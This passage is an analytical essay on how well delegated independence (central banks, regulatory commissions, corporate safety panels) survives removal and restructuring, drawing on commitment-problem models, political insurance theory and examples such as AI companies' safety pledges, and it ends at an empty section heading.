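# Durability of delegated independence against removal and restructuring

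## What it takes for delegated authority to last

Governments and companies often delegate decisions to bodies they do not direct day to day. For example, a parliament lets a central bank set interest rates, or a company lets a safety committee decide whether a product is fit for release. Independent regulators have a long history in the United States. In Europe, they spread very quickly from the end of the 1980s (Gilardi 2007). Governments there placed them outside the ordinary chain of delegation from voters through parliament and ministers to the civil service.

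The person or body that hands over a decision is the *principal*, and the one that receives it is the *delegate*. Principals delegate because the delegate has more time or knowledge, or because they want their commitments to be believed. For example, a government that wants lenders to trust it on inflation gives control of interest rates to people who don't have to win elections. This gives lenders little reassurance if the government can take back control the following week.

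### A promise to stop

Suppose a company that develops AI systems announces that it will halt its next system if tests show it has crossed some danger threshold. The announcement is easy to make, and it reassures customers, regulators and the people the company wants to hire. But by the time the bad test results arrive, the company has spent the money on training, buyers are waiting, and a rival is perhaps three months behind. Going ahead now looks better than stopping, even to managers who made the promise sincerely. Outsiders can work this out in advance, so they discount the promise from the start. This is a *commitment problem*, in which a principal gains by promising an action now but will prefer to break the promise later, so others do not believe it.

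Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made roughly this promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text as saying that the scheme "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran the safety procedures. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise.

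When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that one company acting alone might find it impossible to build the safeguards for the higher levels. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. These reasons are serious, but a company tempted to abandon its commitments would find similar ones, and outsiders have no good way to tell the difference. The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now put no value on any AI company's safety promises. Anthropic also made the change before its models reached the higher levels,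 which shows that a principal can revise a commitment before it becomes inconvenient.

Nine months later, in late November 2026, the company did postpone training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. It said it might extend the delay if progress by January did not satisfy it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This is some evidence of good faith, but weaker evidence of what the company would do if stopping were expensive, since its shares rose about 7% on the news. The delay was also not binding. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive's own statement, describes the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, to be made more formal over time. Anthropic (2026) had already stated in its public log of policy changes that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which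 also left it free to continue.

### Handing the judgment to someone else

The company could instead give the decision to a panel of outsiders who own no shares and earn no bonus. The panel might read the test results and order a halt. But if the chief executive can replace the panel with a friendlier one within hours, the company is still making the decision.

The panel's members know this too, and may never order the halt. Gehring (2004), in *The consequences of delegation*, argues that a principal can control an agency through its budget, its appointments or detailed legislation, but that successful oversight may need no visible act, because an agent can foresee the sanction and adapt. So if nobody has ever dismissed a panel, it may be very secure, or it may never have refused the company anything. Gehring also distinguishes an ordinary agent from a body with real independence, which is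 closer to a fiduciary because it has discretion to pursue the principal's interest without the principal's immediate oversight. The panel fits this second description, since its job is to serve the company's lasting interest even when, as on the day of the bad test results, that interest conflicts with what the company wants at the time.

The panel is protected by the *reversal cost*, the total legal, political and financial burden on the principal of taking the decision back. Delegation makes the promise credible when this cost exceeds what the principal would gain by breaking the promise. Economists have modeled this comparison formally. Delay is part of the cost. If replacing the panel takes three months of notices and votes, the replacement comes too late for a release planned for Friday.

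Written rules are only part of what makes a delegated body hard to remove or restructure. *Legal independence* is the independence set out in statutes, charters or treaties, while *de facto independence* is what a body has in practice. A body can have one without much of the other. A panel whose members have secure terms of office but all hope for jobs at the company afterwards has considerable legal independence but little de facto independence. A committee with no legal protection may be quite safe if half the research staff would resign over its dismissal.

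### Ulysses and his crew

The usual example of binding oneself comes from Homer. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore whatever he orders next. The political theorist Jon Elster opens the chapter on constitutions in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) with a passage in which Spinoza applies the story to kings who instruct their judges to enforce the law even against the king.

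Elster was once fairly sympathetic to this comparison, and suggested in an earlier book that one could see independent central banks and regular elections as ways for a democracy to bind itself. By the time of *Ulysses Unbound* (Elster 2000), he had largely changed his mind, influenced by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who had objected that political actors "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than the view Seip was rejecting.

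Elster explains his reasons most clearly in a related essay, *Ulises revisitado*. He discusses the French constitution of 1791, which forbade the king to bring troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its consent. The assembly made this rule without the king, to constrain him, because he had massed soldiers around Versailles two years before. Similarly, if 51% of a constitutional assembly favours strong property rights and expects to lose its majority soon, it can write those rights into the constitution by simple majority and require 67% to remove them. The higher threshold then mostly constrains the other side.

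Even a group that means to bind itself has a difficulty that Ulysses did not have. A person who inherits money and distrusts himself can buy a certificate that the bank will not cash for a year. Elster argues that a society has no such outside party to hold it to its commitments, except perhaps an international institution with powers of enforcement, such as the International Monetary Fund. Constitutions therefore make change difficult but not impossible, and people willing to act outside the constitution can override even a clause that forbids its own amendment. A legislature or a company's board can also generally replace the people it appointed to restrain it, which Ulysses could not do at sea.

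Delegated bodies are deliberately given very different degrees of independence. In 1989–90, the Hungarian assembly created a constitutional court with power to strike down parliament's laws, which Elster counts as genuine self-binding. Romania's assembly, by contrast, made it possible in 1991 to rescind its court's decisions, so they were not final.

Making a delegation harder to reverse is not always better, because it also hinders a principal that has found a real mistake. Elster quotes Tocqueville, who helped draft the French constitution of 1848 and came to think it safer to make orderly change easy than to try to make a form of government eternal. Anthropic makes a similar argument for rewriting its policy.

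### How commissions and companies are put together

In the United States, independent agencies are usually multi-member commissions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, is typical. As Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, Congress created it in 1914 with five commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The Congressional Research Service divides the appointment process into three stages: the president selects, vets and nominates a candidate, the Senate considers the nomination, and the president makes the appointment.

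Congress writes the rest of the protection into the statute that sets up each body. It can set fixed terms, limit removal, specify how the chair is chosen, and let a member stay on after a term ends until a successor arrives, as the Congressional Research Service's *Appointment and Confirmation of Executive Branch Leadership* (2021) explains. Much of the protection comes from the limit on removal. On a five-member body with seven-year terms, about three seats open every four years, so a president who has to wait for vacancies may not appoint a majority until late in a first term. A president with *at-will removal*, the power to dismiss for any reason or none, does not have to wait. *For-cause protection* takes that power away by allowing dismissal only for stated reasons, which for the FTC were inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office.

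A company has a shorter chain of delegation. Stockholders elect the board of directors, the board hires and dismisses the chief executive, and the executives run the business. Under Delaware law, where many large American companies are incorporated, holders of a majority of the stockholder votes can normally remove a director without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, stockholders normally need cause.

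How hard it is to take powers back from a delegate inside a company depends largely on which document grants them. A chief executive can usually rewrite an internal policy, and a board can disband a committee it set up by resolution. Changing the charter, the company's founding document, normally requires both a board resolution and a stockholder vote. That requirement is a real obstacle in a company with thousands of investors who disagree, but closer to a formality when one person controls the board and most of the votes.

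### Five ways to take a decision back

The most direct way to end delegated independence is to dismiss the people who hold it. In March 2025 President Trump removed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, despite a rule that commissioners could be removed only for cause (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections*, 2026). The Supreme Court held in June 2026 that the rule was unconstitutional. On the same day, it ruled narrowly against the administration over its dismissal of a Federal Reserve official (Bomboy, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, 2026). In a corporate example, three of the four OpenAI directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 lost their seats within days, although nobody outside the board had the legal power to remove them.

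A principal can also leave the people in place and overrule their decision, or amend the rule they apply. Elster notes that when India's supreme court struck down laws as unconstitutional, parliament regularly responded by amending the constitution. Each amendment was legal, but together they left the court with much less final authority than the constitution's text gave it. Anthropic did the corporate equivalent when it removed its pause promise.

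A body's independence can also be weakened less visibly than by removal or restructuring, by cutting its money or staff or by leaving it without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act. A body without a quorum keeps its legal powers but cannot use them. Congress sets the budgets of the two main American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, whereas other financial regulators set their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators*. In 2023, OpenAI promised a long-term safety team a fifth of the company's computing power, but Fortune reported the next year that the team had never received it.

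Reorganization moves the decision to another body while the original delegate stays in place. Britain moved banking supervision from the Bank of England to a new authority in 1998 and returned it to the Bank in 2013. When the health team of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, moved into a new Google division, the panel of outside reviewers that DeepMind had set up for the team ended.

Last, a principal can dissolve the body. Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the country's oldest regulatory commission, at the end of 1995. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in March 2019 and disbanded it just over a week later.

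A rule against one way of taking back authority does not prevent the others. For most of its history, the FTC's commissioners could be removed only for cause, but Congress could still have cut the agency's budget, rewritten its statute or abolished it. A financial regulator funded by its own fees does not depend on congressional appropriations, but Congress can still overturn its rules under the Congressional Review Act. A principal who wants the decision back will look for the easiest way to get it, so a delegate's security depends more on its weakest protection than on its strongest. For example, a strong charter clause against removing members of a company's safety committee may do little to protect the committee if the chief executive sets its budget.

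However, the ways to take back authority are only partial substitutes for one another. A budget cut will not stop a decision due on Friday, and dissolving a regulator ends any useful work it was doing. Different people also often control them. A president can dismiss a commissioner without Congress but needs Congress to abolish the commission, so a president who faces a hostile Congress has only some of the five available. A founder who is chief executive and holds most of a company's votes may have all five.

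## How the cost of reversal decides whether delegation works

Economists have studied the cost of reversal most closely in monetary policy, because the temptation to break a promise is easy to model there. If workers and firms believe a government's promise of low inflation, they sign wage contracts for the coming year that assume prices will barely rise. The government can then create a boom by raising inflation, which makes labour cheaper in real terms and leads firms to hire more people. But workers and firms can anticipate this, so they build high inflation into the contracts from the start, and the country gets high inflation without a boom.

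*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that even a government that wants exactly what its citizens want can have reason to abandon an announced policy. Suppose it would be best if nobody built on a certain flood plain, and the government announces that it will never pay for dams there. Once houses are built, protecting them makes sense, and people build because they know this. The Nobel committee's background paper for the economists' 2004 prize extends the point to tax rates. Kydland and Prescott proposed making policy rules slow and difficult to change except in emergencies, for example by having Congress pass rules that take effect only two years later.

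### The temptation in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, turned the inflation story into a model that most later work on delegation took over. A version with simple numbers is enough to follow the argument. Let the government's loss in a given year be

½p² + ½(p − e − 2)²

where p is inflation and e is the inflation people expected when they signed their contracts. The first term is the harm done by inflation itself. The second is about output, which rises above its normal level only when inflation comes as a surprise, that is, when p is greater than e. The government would like output to be 2 above normal, and it loses more the further it falls short.

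The government chooses p after the contracts are signed, so it takes e as given. As p rises, the loss changes at a rate of p through the first term and p − e − 2 through the second. The loss is smallest where these rates add up to zero, which gives p = (e + 2)/2. If people expect inflation of 0, the government will choose 1, and if they expect 1, it will choose 1.5. Expectations settle only when they match the government's choice. Setting e = p in the formula gives p = 2, and the loss is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4.

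If the government could commit to p = 0, people would expect 0 and the loss would be ½ × 4 = 2. Output is the same with or without commitment, since people anticipate p correctly in both cases. The extra loss of 2 without commitment arises because the government can't make a believable promise.

Reputation can partly substitute for a delegate. Suppose people react to a broken promise by expecting inflation of 2 the following year. Breaking a promise of zero inflation to get a boom lowers the loss from 2 to 1 this year but raises it from 2 to 4 next year. A government that cares about next year at least half as much as this one will keep its word, so it is mainly impatient governments that need a delegate. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, found something similar in their own example of a reputational equilibrium. Inflation lay between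 the ideal rule and the outcome without commitment, and was closer to the latter the more heavily the policymaker discounted the future.

### A tougher central banker

Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who gives the inflation term four times its normal weight sets 4p + (p − e − 2) = 0. With e = p, inflation is 0.5 instead of 2, and it approaches zero as the weight increases.

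A central banker who hates inflation will do little to cushion employment against a large supply shock, such as a jump in oil prices, so employment swings more than it should. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

To avoid this drawback, Carl Walsh (1995) and others proposed a contract that fines the banker in proportion to inflation. In the example, a fine of 2 for each unit of inflation exactly cancels the temptation and brings p to zero, while leaving the banker free to respond to shocks as society would want.

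Both schemes assume that the government will not interfere after it appoints the banker or signs the contract. But the government still has the preferences that caused the problem, so once people have signed their wage contracts, it would like to fire the conservative banker or waive the fine.

### McCallum's objection

McCallum (1995) made this complaint in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*. He argued that if the lack of a way to commit is a problem for a central bank, it is equally a problem for the bank and the government taken together. A contract between the two "merely" relocates the motive for breaking the promise, because the government then has that motive when it decides whether to enforce the contract.

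This was the second fallacy McCallum identified. The first was the assumption that a central bank must give in to the temptation to inflate unless something binds it. McCallum saw no necessary connection between a bank's average money creation and its response to the business cycle, so a bank could choose not to inflate and still react to recessions. If he is right, the model exaggerates the problem that delegation is meant to solve. Central bankers do seem able to recognise a pattern that hurts them every year. But the second problem would remain, because the government could still stop a bank that had chosen not to inflate.

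The economist Alberto Alesina defended Rogoff's proposal by arguing that dismissing a central banker is harder than going back on an announcement. Rotondi (2000) pointed out that Alesina was implicitly assuming that replacing the banker would be costly enough to deter the government. Walsh's contract would also work under that assumption. The argument therefore depends on how large the cost has to be.

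### What a given cost buys

Suppose overruling the delegate costs the government a fixed amount c, in the same units as its loss. The delegate promises inflation of k, and people believe it, so e = k. If the government leaves the delegate alone, inflation is k and the loss is ½k² + 2.

If it overrules, it chooses p = (k + 2)/2, as before. The two terms of the loss are then equal, at (k + 2)²/8 each, and together they come to (k + 2)²/4. Before paying the cost, the government's gain from overruling is

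½k² + 2 − (k + 2)²/4 = (2 − k)²/4.

People will believe the promise only if 2 − k is no more than 2√c, so the lowest credible inflation is 2 − 2√c, for c between 0 and 1.

| Cost of overruling (c) | Lowest credible inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

If the cost of reversal, c, is 0, McCallum is completely right and delegation gains nothing. If c = 1, the promise of zero inflation is fully credible, and making the delegate even harder to overrule adds nothing. Between these values, the benefit rises fastest at first, and c = 0.25 already gives three quarters of it. The government never incurs c here, because it makes only promises it has no reason to break.

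However, the cost of reversal needed depends on how strongly the government is tempted to reverse. If the government wanted output to be 4 above normal instead of 2, then by the same steps a promise of zero would need a cost of 4, four times as much. A delegate who is safe under one government may therefore be in danger under a more ambitious one, even though no rule has changed.

In a passage that Rotondi quotes, Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini replied to McCallum that the standard model requires the cost of changing the institution to be high only while existing wage contracts run. A government that needs eighteen months to replace its central banker can't use the replacement to surprise people who renegotiate their wages every twelve months.

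### Jensen's version, and the replies

Henrik Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, largely agreed with McCallum. In his model, the government announces a contract that fines the central bank for inflation. People then set wages, and the government can still change the fine before the bank acts. The cost to the government is proportional to the square of the change, so small changes cost almost nothing but large ones are very costly. Jensen thought this assumption was natural if the "contract" stands for a whole system of monetary regulations.

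Rotondi gives the resulting formula for inflation, which is 2/(1 + 4φ) with the numbers used here, where φ is the weight of the reversal cost. A weight of 1 lowers inflation to 0.4, and a weight of 10 lowers it to about 0.05. Inflation stays above zero for any finite weight.

Jensen's result is consistent with the table, where a cost of 1 was enough, because the two assume different kinds of cost. With a fixed cost, the government bears the full amount even for a slight change, so it may well not bother. With Jensen's cost, the first small change costs almost nothing, so the government always makes it. Real delegations involve both kinds. Dismissing a commissioner is close to all-or-nothing, whereas a principal can trim a budget by 2% this year and 2% the next. Jensen's result is a better guide to the gradual methods, and it gives some reason to expect that a delegate with strong protection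 against dismissal will still slowly lose independence.

Jensen also found that the cost of reversal can make zero inflation harder to sustain if the game repeats every year and people punish a broken promise as before. Without delegation, breaking the promise brings the government a gain of 1 and a loss of 2 the following year, so it keeps the promise only if it values next year at least half as much as this year. With delegation and φ = 1, the gain falls to 0.33, but the loss falls much further, to 0.4, because delegation makes the punishment years less bad. The government then has to value next year at least 83% as much as this year. Jensen concluded that economists had put too much emphasis on delegation.

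Driffill and Rotondi (2003), in *Delegation of monetary policy*, disagreed. They kept Jensen's model but let the government announce a harsher fine than it means to apply. Their *Appendix to 'Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation'* gives the derivation. With φ = 1, the government does best by announcing a fine of 2.8 and routinely applying one of 2, just enough to produce zero inflation. Because the cost rises with the square of the gap between the two fines, cutting the applied fine further would raise that cost sharply. The government therefore has to value next year at only about 17% of this year, compared with 50% when it runs monetary policy itself.

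So delegation can do more than relocate the problem. But under this scheme the government incurs a loss every year from the gap between 2.8 and 2. Including that loss, its total loss in the example is 2.32, compared with 2.40 under Jensen's one-shot outcome, where inflation is 0.4. The one-shot outcome already achieves most of the reduction from 4. It is also hard to picture a real legislature announcing a penalty every year that everyone knows it will partly waive.

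In his earlier paper, Rotondi gave the central banker a reputation to protect as well. The banker announces an inflation target and keeps to it whether or not the government changes the fine. The government can gain from a change only if the banker goes along with it, so it has no reason to incur the cost of reversal. Rotondi showed that this cost can then be quite small. If the banker is reasonably patient, a weight below 0.5 is enough.

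Rotondi quotes McCallum himself as conceding something close to this. In New Zealand, the government and the central bank's governor at that time published an agreed inflation target. McCallum wrote that the main effect of such an arrangement was to make it harder for the government to press the bank to inflate. That is a more useful description of what a contract does than the idea of a government fining its own banker. It also means that much depends on the banker, because one who will resign in public, or at least refuse, makes interference harder in a way that no contract can guarantee.

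Other replies relied on openness. Ali al-Nowaihi and Paul Levine (1996), and Berthold Herrendorf (1998), argued that even if the public can't properly monitor what a government does with monetary policy, it can see the terms on which the government has delegated it. Delegation would then help by moving the temptation from a hidden decision to a visible one. Rotondi reports Jensen's reply that this simply assumes the terms are visible. Maurice Obstfeld and Kenneth Rogoff had noted that a government might secretly compensate the banker for the fines.

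In *Deus ex machina*, Bilbiie (2006) obtained Jensen's pessimistic result in two popular models of monetary policy. Bilbiie found that the best form of delegation itself requires commitment, and that costs of reappointment solve the problem only if the government is infinitely averse to change. The theory as a whole supports the claim that even a moderate cost of reversal removes much of the harm from a commitment problem, but whether it can remove all of it depends on the form of the cost and on how the delegate behaves.

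### When the principal ought to win

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why it is a mistake to make reversal as costly as possible, though that would be the safest course if credibility were the only aim. In her model, the government appoints a conservative central banker but can overrule the banker at a cost. The banker acts independently in ordinary times but gives way in an extreme shock, knowing that the government would otherwise accept the cost and overrule.

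To extend the example, suppose that in one year out of twenty a severe recession changes the 2 in the government's loss to 10, and that people sign their contracts before they know which kind of year it will be. A delegate whom nobody can overrule keeps inflation at zero in both kinds of year. The loss is then 2 in an ordinary year and 50 in a recession. The average is 4.40, which is still lower than the average of 6.52 without delegation.

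Suppose now that the government can overrule the delegate at a cost of 1.21. In this model its gain from overruling is always the square of the distance between the inflation it wants and the inflation the delegate chooses, so the delegate is safe if that distance is at most 1.1. People expect inflation of 0.2 on average. In an ordinary year the government wants inflation of (0.2 + 2)/2 = 1.1, so the delegate can keep inflation at zero. In a recession the government wants (0.2 + 10)/2 = 5.1, so the delegate raises inflation to 4 and keeps the job. Inflation of 4 in one year out of twenty and zero in the rest averages 0.2, which matches what people expect.

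The average loss is now 3.66, well below 4.40, and the government again never has to overrule the delegate. If the cost of overruling were 20, the delegate would concede only about 0.5 in a recession and the average loss would rise to 4.21. The best cost is therefore just high enough to protect the delegate in ordinary years, or a little higher.

Debelle and Fischer (1994) made a related case from the experience of the German Bundesbank, then the model of an independent central bank. It had kept prices stable, but doing so had involved two big recessions since 1980. They found this puzzling because the bank supposedly had enormous credibility. They wrote that the research on commitment does not establish that more independence is always better.

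Some laws let a government overrule an independent body but make doing so politically difficult. In Australia, the treasurer can overrule the Reserve Bank on policy but must put the reasons before parliament, along with the bank's own statement. A 2023 government bill would have abolished this power, but critics objected that this would weaken democratic accountability, and the power was kept.

Lohmann's argument depends on a condition that does not always hold outside monetary policy. In her model, the government is most tempted to overrule when doing so also benefits society most, so a finite cost prevents bad overrides but allows good ones. A company, by contrast, may gain most from overruling its safety panel when a finished product is worth billions, whether or not the panel has made a mistake. A moderate cost would then stop the company from interfering in small matters but fail to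 stop it in the one case the panel exists for. Principals can also declare emergencies that suit them, so it matters who decides whether an emergency exists.

### Where the cost comes from

These models assume a cost of reversal without explaining what produces it. Giordani and Spagnolo's *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence* (2001) argues that political institutions can slow the renegotiation of a delegation, reduce what the government gains from renegotiating, or prevent it. The European Central Bank is a strong example, since the governments that set it up by treaty would have to agree on any change. Adam Posen (1995) argued that independence keeps inflation low only where a coalition outside government, above all the financial sector, is ready to defend the bank, although other economists have disputed his evidence.

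*The limits of delegation* (Keefer and Stasavage, 2003) tests the institutional explanation. Veto players are the actors who must all agree before a policy can change, such as a president and a separately elected legislature, or the parties in a coalition. If a single party controls everything, it can take back a delegated power whenever it likes, so a central bank's legal independence should have little effect. If several veto players must agree, one of them may prefer the central bank's policy to what the others would replace it with, and can block the change.

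Keefer and Stasavage's cross-country study of central banks and monetary policy supports this prediction. Where there were multiple veto players, delegation was more likely to make policy credible, and governments were less likely to replace central bank governors for political reasons. Both effects were stronger where the veto players were further apart politically. The result about governors is especially useful because it concerns reversal itself, whereas inflation is affected by many other things.

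Countries with many veto players differ from others in many ways and may simply be better governed, a possibility that a companion study partly checks. In *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, Keefer and Stasavage (2002) compared independent central banks with fixed exchange rates, another common way of promising low inflation. They argued that veto players should be crucial to central bank independence but make no difference to fixed exchange rates. If good government in general were the explanation, it should help both.

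A reform does not always achieve more where there are more veto players. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) argued in *When Does Policy Reform Work* that making a central bank independent should have the most effect in countries with middling constraints on politicians, and their evidence on inflation fitted this. Politicians can get around the reform if constraints are weak, while countries with strong constraints usually did not have very bad policy to begin with. They also described a "seesaw" effect, in which a government that loses control of one instrument makes more use of another, such as public spending.

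Something similar may have happened with appointments. For *(In)dependent Central Banks*, Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues (2024) collected biographies of central bank governors, press coverage and expert opinions for the period since the 1980s, when many countries gave their central banks more independence. They found that the choice of governors became more political over this period, especially after major reforms designed to shield the banks from politicians. A government that finds it hard to overrule a governor has more reason to appoint one whose decisions it expects to accept. This is close to what McCallum predicted, although the models mostly leave out appointments as a place where the problem could reappear.

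## Why politicians insulate agencies and later undo the insulation

In the monetary models, a government comes to regret its own promise. In a democracy, though, the people who want to take back a delegated decision are often the opponents of those who delegated it. This gives politicians another reason to delegate. A party that expects to lose office can insulate an agency or a court so that its rivals can't easily turn it to their own ends, although the party also gives up control while it still holds office. This theory is called *political insurance*. Elster's majority that entrenches property rights before it loses an election is an example.

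### Where the theory comes from

The idea began with the question of why legislators tolerate judges they cannot direct. Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Independent Judiciary in an Interest-Group Perspective*, answered that independent judges make legislators' deals with interest groups last longer and therefore more valuable. For example, farmers will do more for a politician who gives them a price floor if they expect the courts to still enforce it in twenty years. On this view, legislators have a reason both to create independent courts and to leave them alone. Boudreaux and Pritchard (1994), in *Reassessing the role of the independent judiciary in enforcing interest-group bargains*, objected that the theory ignores problems of collective action. All legislatures may benefit if interest groups trust the courts, but each would like to press judges to void its predecessors' deals.

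Terry Moe's *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) applied similar reasoning to agencies and treated elections as the main threat. A group that wins control of government can design an agency as it likes, but its opponents may inherit the agency after the next election. So the group writes detailed rules into the statute, hires professionals who will defend their autonomy, limits political oversight and gives the courts a larger role. De Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (2001) quotes Moe's view that a group would never favour such designs "on technical grounds alone." The designs make the agency less effective, but the group accepts this to protect it from opponents.

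Moe expected insulation to last in the United States because its many veto players make laws hard to repeal. With Michael Caldwell, he argued that formal insulation achieves much less in parliamentary systems, which usually have fewer veto players. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, thought insulation in the United States was less secure than Moe did. If a group loses the election it fears, its opponents may also gain the votes to change the law.

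J. Mark Ramseyer, in *The Puzzling (In)Dependence of Courts* (1994), argued that politicians leave judges alone if they expect elections to continue but do not expect to keep winning them. American parties fit this description well, but Japan's Liberal Democrats governed without interruption for nearly four decades from 1955, and Ramseyer argued that they used postings to reward and punish judges. Tom Ginsburg, in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), extended the argument to constitution-making in Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia. He found that constitutional courts started out stronger where no party could count on winning the first elections, as in South Korea, than where one party dominated.

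A party that fears losing power has a clear reason to create an independent court, but it is less clear why a confident successor would obey it. Matthew Stephenson's *When the Devil Turns* (2003) offers a model in which each party accepts unwelcome rulings now so that the court can still restrain its rival later. This works only if elections are competitive, the parties dislike risk and care enough about the future, and the court's rulings are moderate enough for both to tolerate.

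### What the insurance is worth

Suppose two parties compete for office. In each period, a party has a loss of 0 if its own policy is in force and 10 if its rival's is. An insulated agency would set a policy between the two, giving each party a loss of 3. Both parties have a discount factor of 0.9, so they count a loss in the next period as 0.9 of the same loss today. A loss of 1 in every later period therefore counts today as 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9.

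Without insulation, a party that expects to hold power half the time would lose an average of 5 in each later period. Insulating the agency makes the party lose 3 now, because it gives up its own policy, but reduces its loss by 2 in each later period. Those reductions are together worth 18, so the net gain is 15.

If the party's prospects improve and it expects to hold power 90% of the time, its average loss without insulation would be only 1. With the insulated agency, it loses 3 now and an extra 2 in each later period. Undoing the insulation would therefore gain it 3 now and 18 over the later periods, or 21 in total. The insulation survives only if the party would lose more than 21 by reversing it.

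The gain from insulation is 60 − 90p for a party that expects to hold power a fraction p of the time. The table shows this gain for each party when it is in office and able to choose.

| Party A's expected share of time in power | A's gain from insulation | B's gain from insulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | −21 |
| 25% | 37.5 | −7.5 |
| 50% | 15 | 15 |
| 75% | −7.5 | 37.5 |
| 90% | −21 | 51 |

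As long as neither party expects to hold power more than two thirds of the time, both want to keep the insulation, and it would survive even if reversal cost nothing. If one party expects to govern more often than that, it would rather remove the insulation, while the weaker party values the protection highly. Only the cost of reversal then keeps the insulation in place. A cost of 30 would be enough to deter even a party that expected to govern forever.

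Whether a party insulates an agency also depends on its patience. With a discount factor of 0.5, a loss of 1 in every later period counts as a loss of only 1 today. Insulating at even odds then gives up 3 to save 2, so a short-sighted party won't do it, and will undo any insulation it inherits if it loses little by doing so.

The example leaves out several things that politicians would consider. If one party strips an agency of its protection, the other may retaliate against agencies that the first party cares about, which makes removing the protection less attractive. But a party might also remove it now and restore it shortly before an election it expects to lose. The agency's policy may also drift. If each party's loss from that policy rose from 3 to 6, neither would want the agency insulated at even odds, since the average loss from taking turns is only 5.

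### When the parties can retaliate

de Figueiredo modeled retaliation directly. Two interest groups compete for power over many rounds, and chance decides which of them holds it in each round. The group in power runs its own program and can overturn the other's. A program is worth 1 per round to its own group if it operates alone, and less if both programs operate side by side. Each group spares the other's program for as long as the other has always done the same. After a single breach, each overturns the other's program whenever it can.

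With a discount factor of 0.9 and even odds, this restraint holds if each group gets at least 0.55 per round when both programs operate. If one group holds power 90% of the time, each must get at least 0.91, because the dominant group has little to fear from retaliation. Close competition therefore makes restraint easier, although Moe had treated political uncertainty as the reason groups need protection. The disagreement is partly about what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo measures it by how close the odds are to even, and he accepts that Moe's intuition holds if uncertainty means a group's chance of losing.

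In a further version of the model, a group can make its program permanent at some loss of value. Both groups do this if the loss is small, and neither does if it is large. If the loss is moderate, only the group that rarely wins insulates its program. Moe's examples fit this pattern. Environmentalists wanted to protect the Environmental Protection Agency, consumer groups wanted to protect the Consumer Product Safety Commission, and both had usually been shut out of power. Business groups could expect to return to power, so they had less reason to burden their own programs with rigid procedures. De Figueiredo adds that weak groups therefore get the less effective agencies, which may seem to justify the groups' weakness.

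But de Figueiredo assumes that nobody can undo insulation once it is in place. As the table shows, this is a strong assumption when a weak group has insulated an agency, because the group's opponents will usually be in office and have the most to gain from removing the insulation.

### When Congress insulates

Research on the creation of agencies gives the theory only modest support. In *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis argued that members of Congress seek more insulation when they disagree with the president and expect the disagreement to last, but get it only if they can agree among themselves. Lewis tested this on agencies from 1946 to 1997, using divided government to measure disagreement and the size of the House majority to measure Congress's strength.

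In *The Genesis of Independent Agencies*, Corrigan and Revesz (2017) pointed out that legal scholars had relied on a single study for the claim that divided government leads Congress to protect agency heads from removal. They collected data on 68 agencies that Congress created between 1887 and 2015 and rejected the claim.

In *Disentangling Whether Divided Government Increases the Probability of Insulation in Agency Design*, Lewis (2018) conceded that the book had confused fixed terms with removal protection and had never examined for-cause protection directly. New estimates still suggested that divided government makes insulation more likely when the House majority is large, at around 57% to 63% of the seats. But for four of the five measures of insulation, Lewis could not rule out that divided government had no effect. Lewis also objected that Corrigan and Revesz had left the many ordinary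 bureaus inside government departments out of their sample, so 53 of its 68 agencies had some insulation. *Strategic Delegation*, which describes an experiment with state legislators, points out that political scientists do not agree on how to measure electoral uncertainty or insulation.

### How long agencies survive

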